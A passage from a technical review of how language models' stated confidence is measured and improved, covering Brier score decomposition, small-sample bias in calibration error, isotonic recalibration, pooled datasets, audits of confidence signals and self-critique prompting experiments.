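The discrepancy can be large. Stephenson and colleagues found that, for 4,928 forecasts of sea surface temperature with a Brier score of 0.19, the three-term sum was up to 25% too high when they used few bins. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a discrepancy of 0.003 to 0.006 for language models' stated confidence with ten bins. However, the paper's rounded figures for one model and dataset imply a discrepancy of about 0.017, where the resolution was only 0.023.

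Analysts also disagree about where the extra terms belong. Stephenson and colleagues add them to resolution, because a one-to-one recalibration cannot easily remove them. Siegert points out that computing the decomposition from differences between Brier scores puts the extra terms in the reliability error instead. Two analysts using the same data and bins can therefore report different values for reliability and resolution.

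### Small samples

More bins hide less, but each one then contains fewer answers. A success rate estimated from nₖ answers differs from the true rate by chance, with a variance of fₖ(1 − fₖ)/nₖ. Reliability error and resolution both square these rates, so the chance deviations add up instead of cancelling. In a test of N answers, the average excess is

- for reliability error, Σ fₖ(1 − fₖ) / N
- for resolution, [Σ fₖ(1 − fₖ) − b(1 − b)] / N

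where the sums run over the bins. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time at each of ten confidence levels. Its confidence carries no information, but a test with 100 answers will show a resolution of about 0.019 on average. That is almost twice the true resolution of the overconfident model in the previous section's main example.

Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, found that the standard method overestimates reliability error, underestimates the uncertainty term, and can overestimate or underestimate resolution. Resolution comes out too low when a few bins separate right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, because the sum in the formula is then smaller than b(1 − b). This is rare for language models, so small samples usually inflate both reliability error and resolution. Ferro and Fricker also proved that no unbiased decomposition exists.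 Their correction estimates the excess from the data and subtracts it, which reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it.

*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (Siegert, 2013) reports a simulation of 100 tests, each with 250 forecasts at six probability levels. The true reliability error was 0.034 and the true resolution was 0.029. The standard estimates of both were about 0.003 too high on average. The correction reduced the average error to about 0.001 for reliability error and less than 0.001 for resolution, but it did not reduce the variation between tests. The estimates had standard deviations of about 0.012 for reliability error and 0.008 for resolution, so a single test of this size can't reliably detect a gain in resolution of 0.005.

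ECE has the same upward bias because it counts chance gaps between confidence and accuracy as miscalibration in either direction. Xi and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.015 for one method on 10,000 responses. In ten random samples of 500 of those responses, ECE ranged from 0.028 to 0.053, about two to four times as high. AUROC and the Brier score were more stable. *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (2026) warns that this bias exaggerates miscalibration most in small subgroups. A difference in ECE between a large test set and a small one may therefore reflect only their sizes.

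### The CORP method

Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan designed the CORP method to remove the arbitrary choice of bins. It finds the best order-preserving correction of the confidences and reads the three terms from score differences. For a language model it works as follows:

1. Sort the answers by confidence and treat each distinct confidence level as a group.
2. Wherever a group has a higher success rate than the next group up, merge the two and compute their joint success rate. Repeat until the success rate never falls as confidence rises.
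3. Replace each confidence with the success rate of its final group.
4. Compute the average score of the original confidences, of the corrected ones, and of a constant forecast of the base rate.

The three terms are then the same score differences as in Siegert's version of Murphy's identity. Dimitriadis and colleagues call the first term miscalibration and the second discrimination, a word they use more narrowly than usual.

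For example, a model might give five answers with confidences of 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90%, which turn out wrong, right, wrong, right and right. The third answer has higher confidence than the second but is wrong while the second is right, so the procedure merges the two into a group with a success rate of 50%. The corrected confidences are 0, 50, 50, 100 and 100%. The Brier score is 0.19 for the original confidences, 0.10 for the corrected ones and 0.24 for the base rate of 60%. Miscalibration is therefore 0.19 − 0.10 = 0.09 and discrimination is 0.24 − 0.10 = 0.14, and 0.09 − 0.14 + 0.24 gives back the original score of 0.19.

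Step 2 is isotonic regression, and no other order-preserving correction gets a better score on the same data under any proper scoring rule. The terms add up exactly, and neither miscalibration nor discrimination can be negative. For the Brier score, these two terms equal Murphy's reliability error and resolution if the success rate never falls as confidence rises. Otherwise they differ, because CORP doesn't count information in the wrong order as discrimination. In the previous section's example of a model with its two confidence levels swapped, CORP would merge the two groups, and discrimination would be zero.

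On the rain forecasts for Niamey, the method separates miscalibration from poor discrimination, which the Brier score combines. The European weather centre's forecasting system had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 of a constant forecast and the 0.234 of a reference forecast based on past weather. The European system had higher discrimination than the reference forecast (0.044 against 0.032) and scored worse only because its miscalibration was also higher (0.066 against 0.022).

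CORP still overstates how well the correction works when it fits and scores the correction on the same answers. In the example above, it moved three confidences to 0 or 100% based on three answers. *Isotonic Recalibration under a Low Signal-to-Noise Ratio* (2023) notes that isotonic regression tends to overfit at the lowest and highest values. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) proves that isotonic regression's calibration error on its own fitting data is always zero, so a researcher who tests the correction on those same answers will find perfect calibration for any model.

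Because the corrected score is too good, the estimates of miscalibration and discrimination are both too high by the same amount. The standard binned terms have this fault too. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* concludes that they overstate how good the score could be after recalibration. The error can be small. In an example from *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (2026), the score difference gave a miscalibration of 1.259 when the true value was 1.227. Independent data or cross-validation would reduce the bias. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) instead corrects the forecasts with a straight line, which has less freedom to fit noise but misses any miscalibration with a more complicated shape.

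In *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied CORP to predictors that read a language model's activations and estimate whether a passage contains the answer to a question. They compared two ways of training the predictors. For one model, the better method had a Brier score of 0.088, compared with 0.106 for the other. Most of the gain came from better discrimination, which was 0.167 compared with 0.152, while miscalibration differed by only 0.002. They treated the discrimination and miscalibration values as descriptive because CORP had fitted its correction to the test labels, and based their main conclusion on the Brier scores.

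### When the answers change

Asking a model to criticize its answer may lead it to change the answer. The Brier scores before and after are then not comparable, because the uncertainty term depends on accuracy.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 50% confidence to 20 answers, all of them wrong, and 90% to the other 80, of which 60 are right. After a critique, it corrects the 20 wrong answers it had given 50% and gives 90% confidence to all 100. The Brier score improves from 0.218 to 0.170, which looks like better confidence even though resolution falls from 0.09 to zero and AUROC from 0.75 to 0.5. The score improves because higher accuracy lowers the uncertainty term and because 90% is now closer to the success rate.

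The user of this model is better off, with 20 more right answers. AUROC fell because the model corrected exactly the mistakes it had given low confidence, leaving only the mistakes it had not. So when the answers change, AUROC is not a fair comparison either. The cleanest design holds the answers fixed. The model may reconsider its confidence, but the researcher scores that confidence against the original answer. If the intervention is meant to change answers, the researcher can report how many went from wrong to right and from right to wrong, and judge the confidence separately.

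Missing confidences cause a similar problem, because they change which answers count. Xi and colleagues could extract a stated confidence from only 72% of one model's responses on the NQ-open dataset. ECE was 0.436 on those responses, but counting every missing confidence as 0% lowered it to 0.410. An intervention that makes a model follow the required format more often can therefore change the results without affecting the model's judgement. Comparing methods only on questions where every method produced a confidence avoids this.

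### Pooling easy and hard datasets

Researchers often combine several datasets and report one figure for all of them. If some datasets are much harder than others, a model can score well by recognizing which dataset a question comes from.

For example, Xi and colleagues report that the model Qwen3-14B had accuracies of 73%, 44%, 27% and 7% on four sets of factual questions, with the same number of responses in each set. A method that gave every answer the accuracy of its dataset as its confidence would have a resolution of zero and an AUROC of 0.5 within each dataset, but a resolution of 0.059 and an AUROC of 0.79 on the pooled data. The model's actual stated confidence had an average resolution of about 0.031 within the four datasets.

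If no two datasets share a confidence level, the pooled figure splits exactly:

pooled resolution = Σ v(b_d − b)² + Σ v × (resolution within the dataset)

where v is a dataset's share of the answers, b_d its accuracy and b the overall accuracy. The first sum depends only on which datasets the researcher combined. Adding a very easy or a very hard one can raise it without any change to the model.

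Knowing which kinds of questions are hard helps someone who asks the same mixture, but not someone who asks only one kind and wants to know which answers to check. An intervention that makes a model more cautious about obscure trivia can raise the pooled AUROC without raising it in any single dataset. Pooling can also hide a real gain if confidence ranks answers better within every dataset but rises too far on the hard datasets.

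### Rare errors

Calibration becomes harder to measure as models improve. Suppose a model gives 99.5% confidence to 1,000 answers. If it is calibrated, it will make about 5 errors, give or take 2. If it errs twice as often, it will make about 10, give or take 3. A count of 7 fits either case, so 1,000 marked answers may not show whether the model errs twice as often as its confidence implies. Discrimination also becomes harder to measure, because AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones. With only 10 wrong answers, a 95% interval around an AUROC of 0.75 typically extends more than 0.1 in each direction.

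Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, derives a limit on how precisely anyone can estimate calibration error from a random sample. Up to a constant and a logarithmic factor, the smallest achievable error in the worst case is

(Lε/m)^(1/3)

where ε is the model's error rate, m is the number of marked answers, and L limits how quickly the gap between confidence and accuracy can change along the confidence scale. If errors become eight times rarer, this limit only halves, so it grows relative to the error rate. To keep the two in proportion, m must grow as 1/ε², which means 100 times as many marked answers when errors become ten times rarer. If the sample is so small that m × ε falls below about 1, meaning that fewer than one error is expected, no method can detect miscalibration as large as the error rate itself.

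With L set to 1, Wang calculates a limit of 0.022 for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam (14,042 questions, 15% errors). The limit is 0.079 for TruthfulQA (817 questions, 40% errors) and 0.136 for GPQA Diamond (198 questions, 50% errors). These are rough guides, because the theorem does not specify the constant and describes the worst case. They are still a reason for caution about an ECE improvement of 0.03 on a few hundred questions. Using the model's confidence to choose which answers to mark, instead of sampling them at random, lowers the limit to the order of √(ε/m).

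### Four checks for an intervention study

1. **Did the researchers hold the answers fixed, or report how they changed?** Without accuracy before and after, a reader can't tell whether a better Brier score came from the answers or from the confidence. The same applies to the share of responses with a usable confidence.

2. **Did AUROC or resolution rise within each dataset?** A fall in ECE alone could come from confidence compression, and a rise in a pooled figure could come from telling the datasets apart. Resolution needs the same bins before and after, and similar numbers of answers.

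3. **Does the method beat an order-preserving correction of the untouched baseline, fitted on separate data?** The researcher fits the correction to the baseline's confidences on one set of marked answers, applies it to the test set, and compares Brier scores there. If the intervention does no better, a formula could have achieved the same result. If it does worse, it may still help users who have no marked answers to fit a formula on. Giving both methods the same correction data makes the comparison fairer, as Zhang and colleagues did with their two training methods.

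4. **Are there intervals for the differences?** Both versions usually answer the same questions, so the interval should be for the paired difference. Questions about the same text are not independent, and resampling them one by one makes the interval too narrow. Zhang and colleagues resampled whole articles instead. For the model described above, AUROC rose from 0.923 to 0.947, with a 95% interval for the gain of 0.014 to 0.034.

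## Audits of model confidence before any correction

An audit measures a model's confidence without trying to improve it, which provides a baseline for judging corrections. If the audit also splits the Brier score into its components, it can show whether a model with low calibration error also has high resolution, meaning that its confidence helps distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. If a model's confidence is already close to the base rate of correct answers, lowering it or narrowing its range can achieve little, and only higher resolution would make it much more useful.

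### Three sources of confidence on the same questions

In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) audited five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They preregistered their hypotheses and pass rules. Four of the models were instruction-tuned, and the fifth was the base version of the largest. The questions came from six sets: well-known facts and obscure facts from PopQA, difficult factual questions from SimpleQA, school arithmetic from GSM8K, and easier and harder problems from MATH. Each model was given 500 questions from each set, including 100 for testing.

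The researchers obtained confidence in three ways:

- **Stated confidence:** the model chose one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea", and a fixed rule turned the label into a probability.
- **Agreement among samples:** the model answered each question ten times, and confidence depended on how far the answers agreed.
- **Internal signal:** a linear predictor read the model's activations before it began to answer. The researchers trained this predictor to tell whether the sampled answers would disagree, not whether the answer would be right.

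They also calibrated these signals separately within each pairing. The five hypotheses fared badly.

| Hypothesis | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| H0 | Different ways of asking for confidence give similar rankings, with correlations of at least 0.60 | Falsified |
| H1 | Agreement is the best calibrated, then the internal signal, then stated confidence | Falsified |
| H2 | Features of the question explain where stated confidence departs from the other signals, and do so across pairings | Not supported |
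| H3 | A comparison of base and instruction-tuned versions | Untested |
| H4 | The internal signal appears at an earlier layer for factual recall than for reasoning, and earlier in larger models | Partly supported |

H1 failed because the three ECEs were almost equal, at 0.036 for stated confidence, 0.037 for the internal signal and 0.043 for agreement. However, each figure covered a different set of questions. For a fair comparison, the researchers compared the signals on the 842 test questions that had all three. These came from 10 of the 30 pairings, and the models got 28% of them right. The last row of the table, calculated from that 28% base rate, shows a constant forecast.

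| Source | ECE | Reliability error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.1713 |
| Internal signal | 0.050 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.1524 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.070 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.1465 |
| Constant forecast of 28% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2023 |

ECE and Brier score rank the three signals in opposite orders. Agreement has twice the resolution of stated confidence, which far outweighs its slightly larger reliability error. The ECEs use 15 bins. With 10 bins, the order stays the same, but stated confidence and the internal signal almost tie.

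Ghosh and colleagues attribute the low ECE of stated confidence to its clustering near the base rate. In nine of the ten pairings, stated confidence never rose above 50% after calibration, and they compare it to a forecaster who always predicts the historical average. The comparison is somewhat too harsh, since stated confidence clearly beats that constant forecast. The variance of a perfectly calibrated forecast equals its resolution, so calibrating a weak signal necessarily leaves it near the base rate, and the clustering is not a separate cause of the low resolution. A resolution of 0.032 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points, compared with about 25 for agreement.

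Because of the calibration, the low ECE is also weak evidence about the confidence the models originally stated. When the researchers asked for a number from 0 to 100 instead of a label, 13,121 of 15,000 responses were 90 or higher. If success rates were anywhere near 28%, that would be extreme overconfidence.

Even the resolution of 0.032 may overstate how informative stated confidence is about individual questions. Each pairing was calibrated separately, so the pooled figure also reflects differences in success rate between pairings. Calibration raised the correlation between stated confidence and the internal signal from 0.09 to 0.83, which the researchers attribute mostly to differences in difficulty between pairings. Such differences are less likely to explain why agreement did better than the other two signals, because all three covered the same questions.

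The models are small and from one family, and the advantage of agreement requires about ten times as much computation. H4 also needs caution because, for factual recall, the early internal signal usually did no better than a predictor given only the words of the question.

### How the question changes the confidence

The test of H0 asked for confidence in two ways besides the five labels. The models gave a number from 0 to 100 and, separately, chose whether to answer or pass. A right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two, and a pass scored zero. The rank correlation was 0.126 between numbers and labels, 0.247 between labels and the choice to answer, and −0.069 between numbers and that choice. Under this scoring, answering has a higher expected score than passing whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds. Yet the models passed on 27% of the questions where they had stated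 confidence of 90% or more.

Some of this apparent instability may come from how it was measured. Rank correlations are unreliable when many values are tied, as they are when most numbers are near 100 and the choice has only two options. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a measure of absolute agreement to compare a ten-point numerical scale with ten verbal phrases. Agreement in confidence averaged 0.95 for GPT-5.2 mini, 0.94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.78 for Llama 3.3 70B. Larger models therefore seem able to give consistent confidence on two similar scales, but this does not show that their confidence would match a choice with rewards attached.

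Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, found no such match across models. The study measured the AUROC of stated confidence in 33 models on an exam. Of these, 20 had also taken a different test that asked whether to keep or withdraw each answer. A model's AUROC on one test did not predict its AUROC on the other (rank correlation 0.00). The questions also differed, so the format may not be the only reason.

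The software that reads confidence from the responses can change an audit's result. An earlier version of Cacioli's study reported an AUROC of 0.530, close to chance, for GPT-oss-120B. The software had filled in 50% for 980 responses in which it found no confidence. Without those responses, the AUROC was 0.800.

Token probabilities depend on the prompt as well. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, isolated this effect by holding the answers, their stated confidence and their correctness labels fixed. They changed only the text placed before an answer when they computed its token probability. Across five open models and four datasets, the average results were:

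| Measure | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence had a higher AUROC than token probability in the first comparison and a lower one in the second. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, changing the prompt changed which measure was better, and the confidence intervals supported the change. Average token probability rose from 15% to 73%, but its average ECE hardly changed because underconfidence was replaced by overconfidence of about the same size.

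Most of the change came from the instruction to give only a short answer, which removed the AUROC advantage of stated confidence even though it did not mention confidence. The effect was much smaller on multiple-choice questions, where the measure with the higher AUROC never changed. If a model is deciding whether to give an answer, Kim and Kang recommend computing token probability under the prompt that produced that answer.

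### Confidence scores for automated decisions

In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) tested confidence scores for a system that acts on answers above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to a person. They collected 10,705 answers from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, which got 81% right, and compared several scores before and after rescaling.

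In this study, the model stated its confidence along with its answer, and that confidence was not corrected. The self-grading score came from a second call, in which the same model judged the answer. Laya is a separate model built to return probabilities, such as the probability that an answer is correct. The trained predictor uses the Gemma model's activations and was trained on about 75,000 marked answers. The last column gives the share of answers the system could handle without review while keeping accuracy on those answers at 95% or higher.

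| Score | ECE | Reliability error | Resolution | Brier score | Brier score after rescaling | AUROC | Automated at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.07 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0% |
| Self-grading | 0.07 | 0.018 | 0.029 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.72 | 0.5% |
| Laya | 0.07 | 0.005 | 0.029 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.2% |
| Token probability | 0.11 | 0.029 | 0.051 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 15.4% |
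| Trained predictor | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.064 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.88 | 62.1% |

Stated confidence ties for the best ECE but is useless for this task, because it took only eight values and no threshold on it produced a set of answers that was even 90% accurate. The trained predictor has the worst ECE in the table, and its Brier score equals that of a constant forecast because its reliability error cancels its resolution. An order-preserving formula removed nearly all of that error. The same kind of formula left stated confidence with a Brier score of 0.15, because stated confidence had little resolution.

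The ECE of stated confidence was low largely because the test was easy. The model was overconfident at most of the confidence values it stated, but about 80% of its answers were right, so high confidence was never far from its accuracy. With the same prompt, it got 60% right on six other datasets, where the same stated confidences would have exceeded its accuracy by about 20 points more.

Scores can be well calibrated without being bunched at a few values. Laya's scores covered a continuous range and closely matched the success rates, but its resolution was less than half the trained predictor's.

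The comparison gives an advantage to the trained predictor, which learned from marked answers to similar questions. Reading-comprehension questions from the SQuAD dataset made up 98.5% of the main test, but the predictor also had the highest AUROC on the six other datasets, at 0.82 against 0.73 for token probability and 0.60 for stated confidence. A larger model might judge its own answers better. Both researchers work for Egen AI, the consulting company that funded the study.

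Stated confidence can also be both poorly calibrated and poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. In *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) tested six reasoning models on medical, legal, financial, mathematical and general questions. The models' stated confidence had an average ECE of 0.279 and an AUROC of 0.603. Its Brier score was 0.307, worse than the 0.25 from always stating 50%.

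The same study reports a persistent trade-off between calibration and discrimination, because one method had the best ECE and another had the best AUROC. But the trade-off looks slight among the best methods, since the one with the best ECE (0.148) had an AUROC of 0.670 and the best AUROC was 0.672.

### Asking about effort instead of confidence

Since stated confidence often has low resolution, asking models a different question might draw out more information. Bhattacharyya and colleagues asked 12 models to complete 38 kinds of task and then rate seven things from 1 to 10, including their confidence, the effort they had spent, their ability to do the task and how pleasant it was. The researchers reversed the effort ratings, so that low effort counted as a prediction of success.

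Effort was the most informative rating. On the hard tasks, its resolution averaged 0.046 across the 12 models, compared with 0.020 for confidence. Its reliability error was also lower, at 0.042 compared with 0.202. The best of the seven ratings beat confidence by an average of 7 to 10 points of AUROC, depending on task difficulty and model type. This margin is inflated because the best rating was chosen using the same data.

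The advantage in resolution is better evidence than the advantage in calibration. An effort rating of 4 out of 10 is not a probability of success, so to calculate reliability error, the researchers rescaled each kind of rating so that its lowest value became 0 and its highest became 1. A different scale would have changed the errors but not the resolution.

A low reliability error can be misleading, as the pleasantness ratings show. On the hard tasks, their average reliability error was 0.107, about half that of confidence, but their resolution was only 0.013. The researchers found that the ratings simply lay closer to the middle of the scale. Gemini 3.0 Flash's confidence showed a similar pattern on the standard tasks, with a reliability error of 0.010 and a resolution that rounded to zero. It was 10 points too high on average, and the square of that gap accounts for the whole error, so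 a constant forecast set 10 points too high would score the same on both measures.

Reported effort may partly reflect the kind of task, since models reported more effort on tasks that need deliberate reasoning. But within individual subject areas it was most often the best predictor of success, and it still predicted success after the researchers controlled for outside ratings of difficulty. It was less useful for recalling facts, where confidence and ability were more often the best predictors.

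### Why an audit cannot identify the cause

Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, comes close to an experiment by asking two larger models for confidence before and after they answered. The results moved in several directions:

| Model and questions | ECE before → after | AUROC before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, logic puzzles | 0.483 → 0.286 | 0.679 → 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.188 → 0.108 | 0.500 → 0.791 |
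| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic puzzles | 0.341 → 0.472 | 0.767 → 0.695 |

GPT-5.4's confidence became much better calibrated on the puzzles, with almost no gain in discrimination. Claude's confidence improved on both measures in mathematics but got worse on both in the puzzles. The later prompt showed the model its answer and also used different wording. No condition changed only one of these, so the results don't show which was responsible.

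Comparisons between model versions are even harder to interpret. In Cacioli's data, AUROC rose from 0.565 in Gemma 3 27B to 0.771 in Gemma 4 31B, and from 0.708 in Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.798 in Opus 4.5. Of the questions that Gemma 3 had got wrong with at least 70% confidence, Gemma 4 answered 83% correctly, but it was almost as confident as Gemma 3 in its wrong answers to the rest. On the same test, Opus 4.5 corrected 35% of Opus 4.1's errors, and its confidence in the remaining errors was 8 points lower. Gemma's AUROC therefore rose mainly because the newer model corrected errors, while Opus's rose mainly because the newer model was less confident in the errors that remained. Developers alter many things between versions, so neither comparison shows which change in training was responsible.

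For H3, the Qwen audit was meant to compare a base model with its instruction-tuned version to see whether instruction tuning weakens the link between stated confidence and the other signals. The base model used almost only the labels "certain" and "no idea", so the researchers excluded its stated confidence and could not make the comparison. Low resolution in the tuned models could therefore come from instruction tuning, the wording of the request or a lack of usable information about their errors. Separating these explanations requires changing one factor at a time, with the same model and questions.

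## Experiments with self-critique prompts

In experiments with self-critique prompts, a model first answers a question and states its confidence. The researcher then sends back the question and the response, and asks the model to look for gaps in its reasoning and give a final answer with a new confidence level. The model receives no outside information, but it does process the question again.

If a model finds real errors when it critiques its answers, it can separate answers that had the same confidence before. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to 100 answers and gets 70 right. It then reviews them, finds gaps in 20, of which only 5 are right, and lowers its confidence in those 20 to 40%. ECE falls from 0.20 to 0.10, AUROC rises from 0.5 to 0.71, and the Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.17. But the request to review might just make the model more cautious about every answer. If all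 100 confidences drop to 80%, ECE is again 0.10, but AUROC stays at 0.5 and the Brier score improves only to 0.22.

The model may also change its answers during the review, so a fair comparison needs the model's accuracy before and after the review, as the first of the four checks requires.

### An early version

In *Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) Improves Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 list the facts relevant to a question, name their sources and reason about them before answering. Averaged over two question sets and two measures of confidence based on token probabilities, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.303 to 0.228. Confidence shifted lower overall, but the model remained overconfident.

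There is some evidence that the prompt also improved discrimination. The model added a reservation to 8.8% of its answers, for example that the evidence was insufficient. Only 25% of those answers were right, compared with 67% of the rest. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the figures were 60% and 70%. If answers with and without a reservation are treated as two levels of confidence, resolution is 0.014 for Fact-and-Reflection and less than 0.001 for step-by-step reasoning. However, some of this gap comes from the marking. Zhao and colleagues counted an answer as right only if it matched the expected label, so a response that the question could not be answered, which was one of the reservations, was always marked wrong.

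### Up to five rounds of self-critique

*CritiCal* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested self-critique on four open models: a Llama, a Qwen, and a version of each trained with DeepSeek-R1 to reason at length. The questions came from six sets, two on single facts, two that required combining facts, and two on mathematics. After answering, each model went through five rounds of critique, seeing all its earlier responses each time. The models stated how sure they were of their answers in some runs and how uncertain they were about the questions in others.

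Averaged over the models, accuracy did not noticeably improve. ECE and AUROC both got worse on the factual questions and slightly better on mathematics. The table shows how self-critique changed the stated confidence of the two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models.

| Model and questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, ComparisonQA (single facts) | 69.7% → 68.4% | 0.195 → 0.238 | 0.628 → 0.630 |
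| Qwen2.5, StrategyQA (combined facts) | 65.1% → 62.9% | 0.226 → 0.238 | 0.612 → 0.603 |
| Qwen2.5, MATH-Perturb | 37.8% → 37.4% | 0.609 → 0.610 | 0.571 → 0.578 |
| Reasoning version, ComparisonQA | 52.4% → 52.3% | 0.326 → 0.327 | 0.598 → 0.602 |
| Reasoning version, StrategyQA | 58.5% → 57.6% | 0.261 → 0.278 | 0.559 → 0.541 |
| Reasoning version, MATH-Perturb | 65.1% → 65.1% | 0.480 → 0.516 | 0.274 → 0.271 |

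ECE rose in all six rows, and AUROC changed by less than 0.02 in each. AUROC changes that small mean little on StrategyQA, where the test apparently had 229 questions, since all the accuracies are multiples of 1/229. With that many questions, a 95% interval around an AUROC of 0.6 would extend about 0.07 in each direction.

ECE can rise because accuracy fell, even if confidence did not rise. For Qwen2.5 on StrategyQA, accuracy fell by 2.2 points and ECE rose by only 1.2, so the drop in accuracy could account for the whole increase. On ComparisonQA, ECE rose by 4.3 points and accuracy fell by 1.3, which suggests that the model became about 3 points more confident.

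The last row is odd. An AUROC of 0.27 means the model was usually more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. With 65% accuracy, overconfidence alone can't produce an ECE above 0.35, so many right answers must have had low recorded confidence. The model may have stated low confidence in those answers, or the software may have misread its responses, as happened in an earlier version of Cacioli's study.

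Zong and colleagues plotted average confidence on three benchmarks. Over the five rounds, Llama's confidence fell on all three, while Qwen's rose. The confidence of the two reasoning versions mostly stayed the same. Self-critique therefore can't be relied on even to lower confidence, and a user who adopted it to reduce overconfidence would make Qwen more overconfident.

### Why a review can raise or lower confidence

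Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, measured two opposing reactions that may explain this. In their main experiment, Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city. A second prompt showed or hid the model's first answer and allowed it to change its answer. The prompt could also include advice attributed to another model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The researchers invented this adviser and made it agree or disagree with the first answer. They calculated confidence from temperature-scaled token probabilities and compared it with what Bayes' rule would give.

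Seeing its own answer made the model more confident, although the answer contained no new information. Without advice, its final confidence was 21 points too high when its first answer was visible and almost exactly right when it was hidden. The model never changed a visible answer unless the advice opposed it. When the researchers attributed the visible answer to a different model, seeing it no longer made Gemma more reluctant to change its mind. This resembles the "ownership bias" that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found.

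Opposing advice lowered confidence too much. Suppose the model is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%

With the first answer hidden, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence on average 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule implies. In this example, that would take its confidence to about 37%, and the model would switch answers. Supporting advice moved it only 1.1 times as far as it should. When Gemma's initial confidence was below 77%, it usually switched even if the adviser who disagreed had 50% accuracy, which is no better than a coin toss on a two-way choice.

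A self-critique prompt could set off both reactions, since it shows the model its own answer and implies that the answer may be flawed. Confidence could then rise or fall for reasons unrelated to whether the answer is right. That would explain why Llama and Qwen moved in opposite directions, but this is a conjecture. Kumaran and colleagues tested neither model, and their criticism came from a supposed adviser rather than from the model itself.

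They also found that the model does reconsider the question. In a very easy task, it had to say which of two numbers was even. When the researchers replaced its first answer with the wrong one, it changed that answer 75% of the time, compared with 9% when they showed its real answer. A review can therefore catch an obvious mistake. It is less likely to help when the model got the answer wrong because it lacked a fact, since a second look doesn't supply that fact. This fits the slight gains on mathematics and the losses on factual questions in the five-round experiment.

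### Other prompts that ask for more thought

*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of asking a model to state its confidence, using 2,012 questions about medical images. In the method closest to self-critique, the model first answered the question. It was then shown its answer as a proposal and asked how likely it was to be correct, with no chance to change it. Other prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, warned the model that it would be punished for confident errors, or had it choose a phrase such as "highly likely".

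No prompt consistently improved calibration in the three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and most of the alternatives did no better than asking for a percentage. The two-stage prompt used four to six times as many output tokens. The best alternative, asking for three guesses with a probability for each, lowered ECE on open-ended questions from 0.419 to 0.356. A simple formula fitted to graded answers lowered it to 0.042.

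Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026), in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, found a clearer case of calibration improving while discrimination did not. They asked 12 open models whether one variable directly causes another, using published causal graphs from medicine, ecology and industry as the answer key. None of their five prompts asked for a review after the answer, but two asked for brief reasoning before it. For one small Gemma model, step-by-step reasoning lowered the ECE of stated confidence on three of the six graphs but did not consistently raise AUROC. They conclude that a prompt can bring confidence closer to overall accuracy without better separating right answers from wrong ones.

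Stated confidence left plenty of room for improvement. Its average AUROC was 0.36 for the smaller models and 0.45 for the larger ones, so wrong answers tended to have higher confidence than right ones. When models wrongly claimed that one variable directly caused another, they gave at least 80% confidence about four times out of five. Agreement among the five prompts had an AUROC of 0.66 for the smaller models and 0.77 for the larger ones. The comparison is not exact, because agreement was scored on the majority answer and stated confidence on each individual answer. With only six graphs, the advantage was also not statistically significant. Still, the results suggest that it may be better to use extra queries to ask the question in different ways and count disagreements than to ask the model to reconsider.

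### Showing the model its own record

The best results for a prompt come from Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *REHEARSE*. Their method gives a model evidence about its past overconfidence, which an ordinary self-critique lacks. It has three steps:

1. The model answers 50 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, stating its confidence each time. The researchers tell it the right answer and a score. With four options, 90% confidence earns 55 points if the answer is right and loses 87 if it is wrong.
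2. They turn the results into a written record, which includes the model's running accuracy, its average confidence and a verdict such as "You are currently overconfident."
3. They put this record before every test question and ask the model to think step by step.

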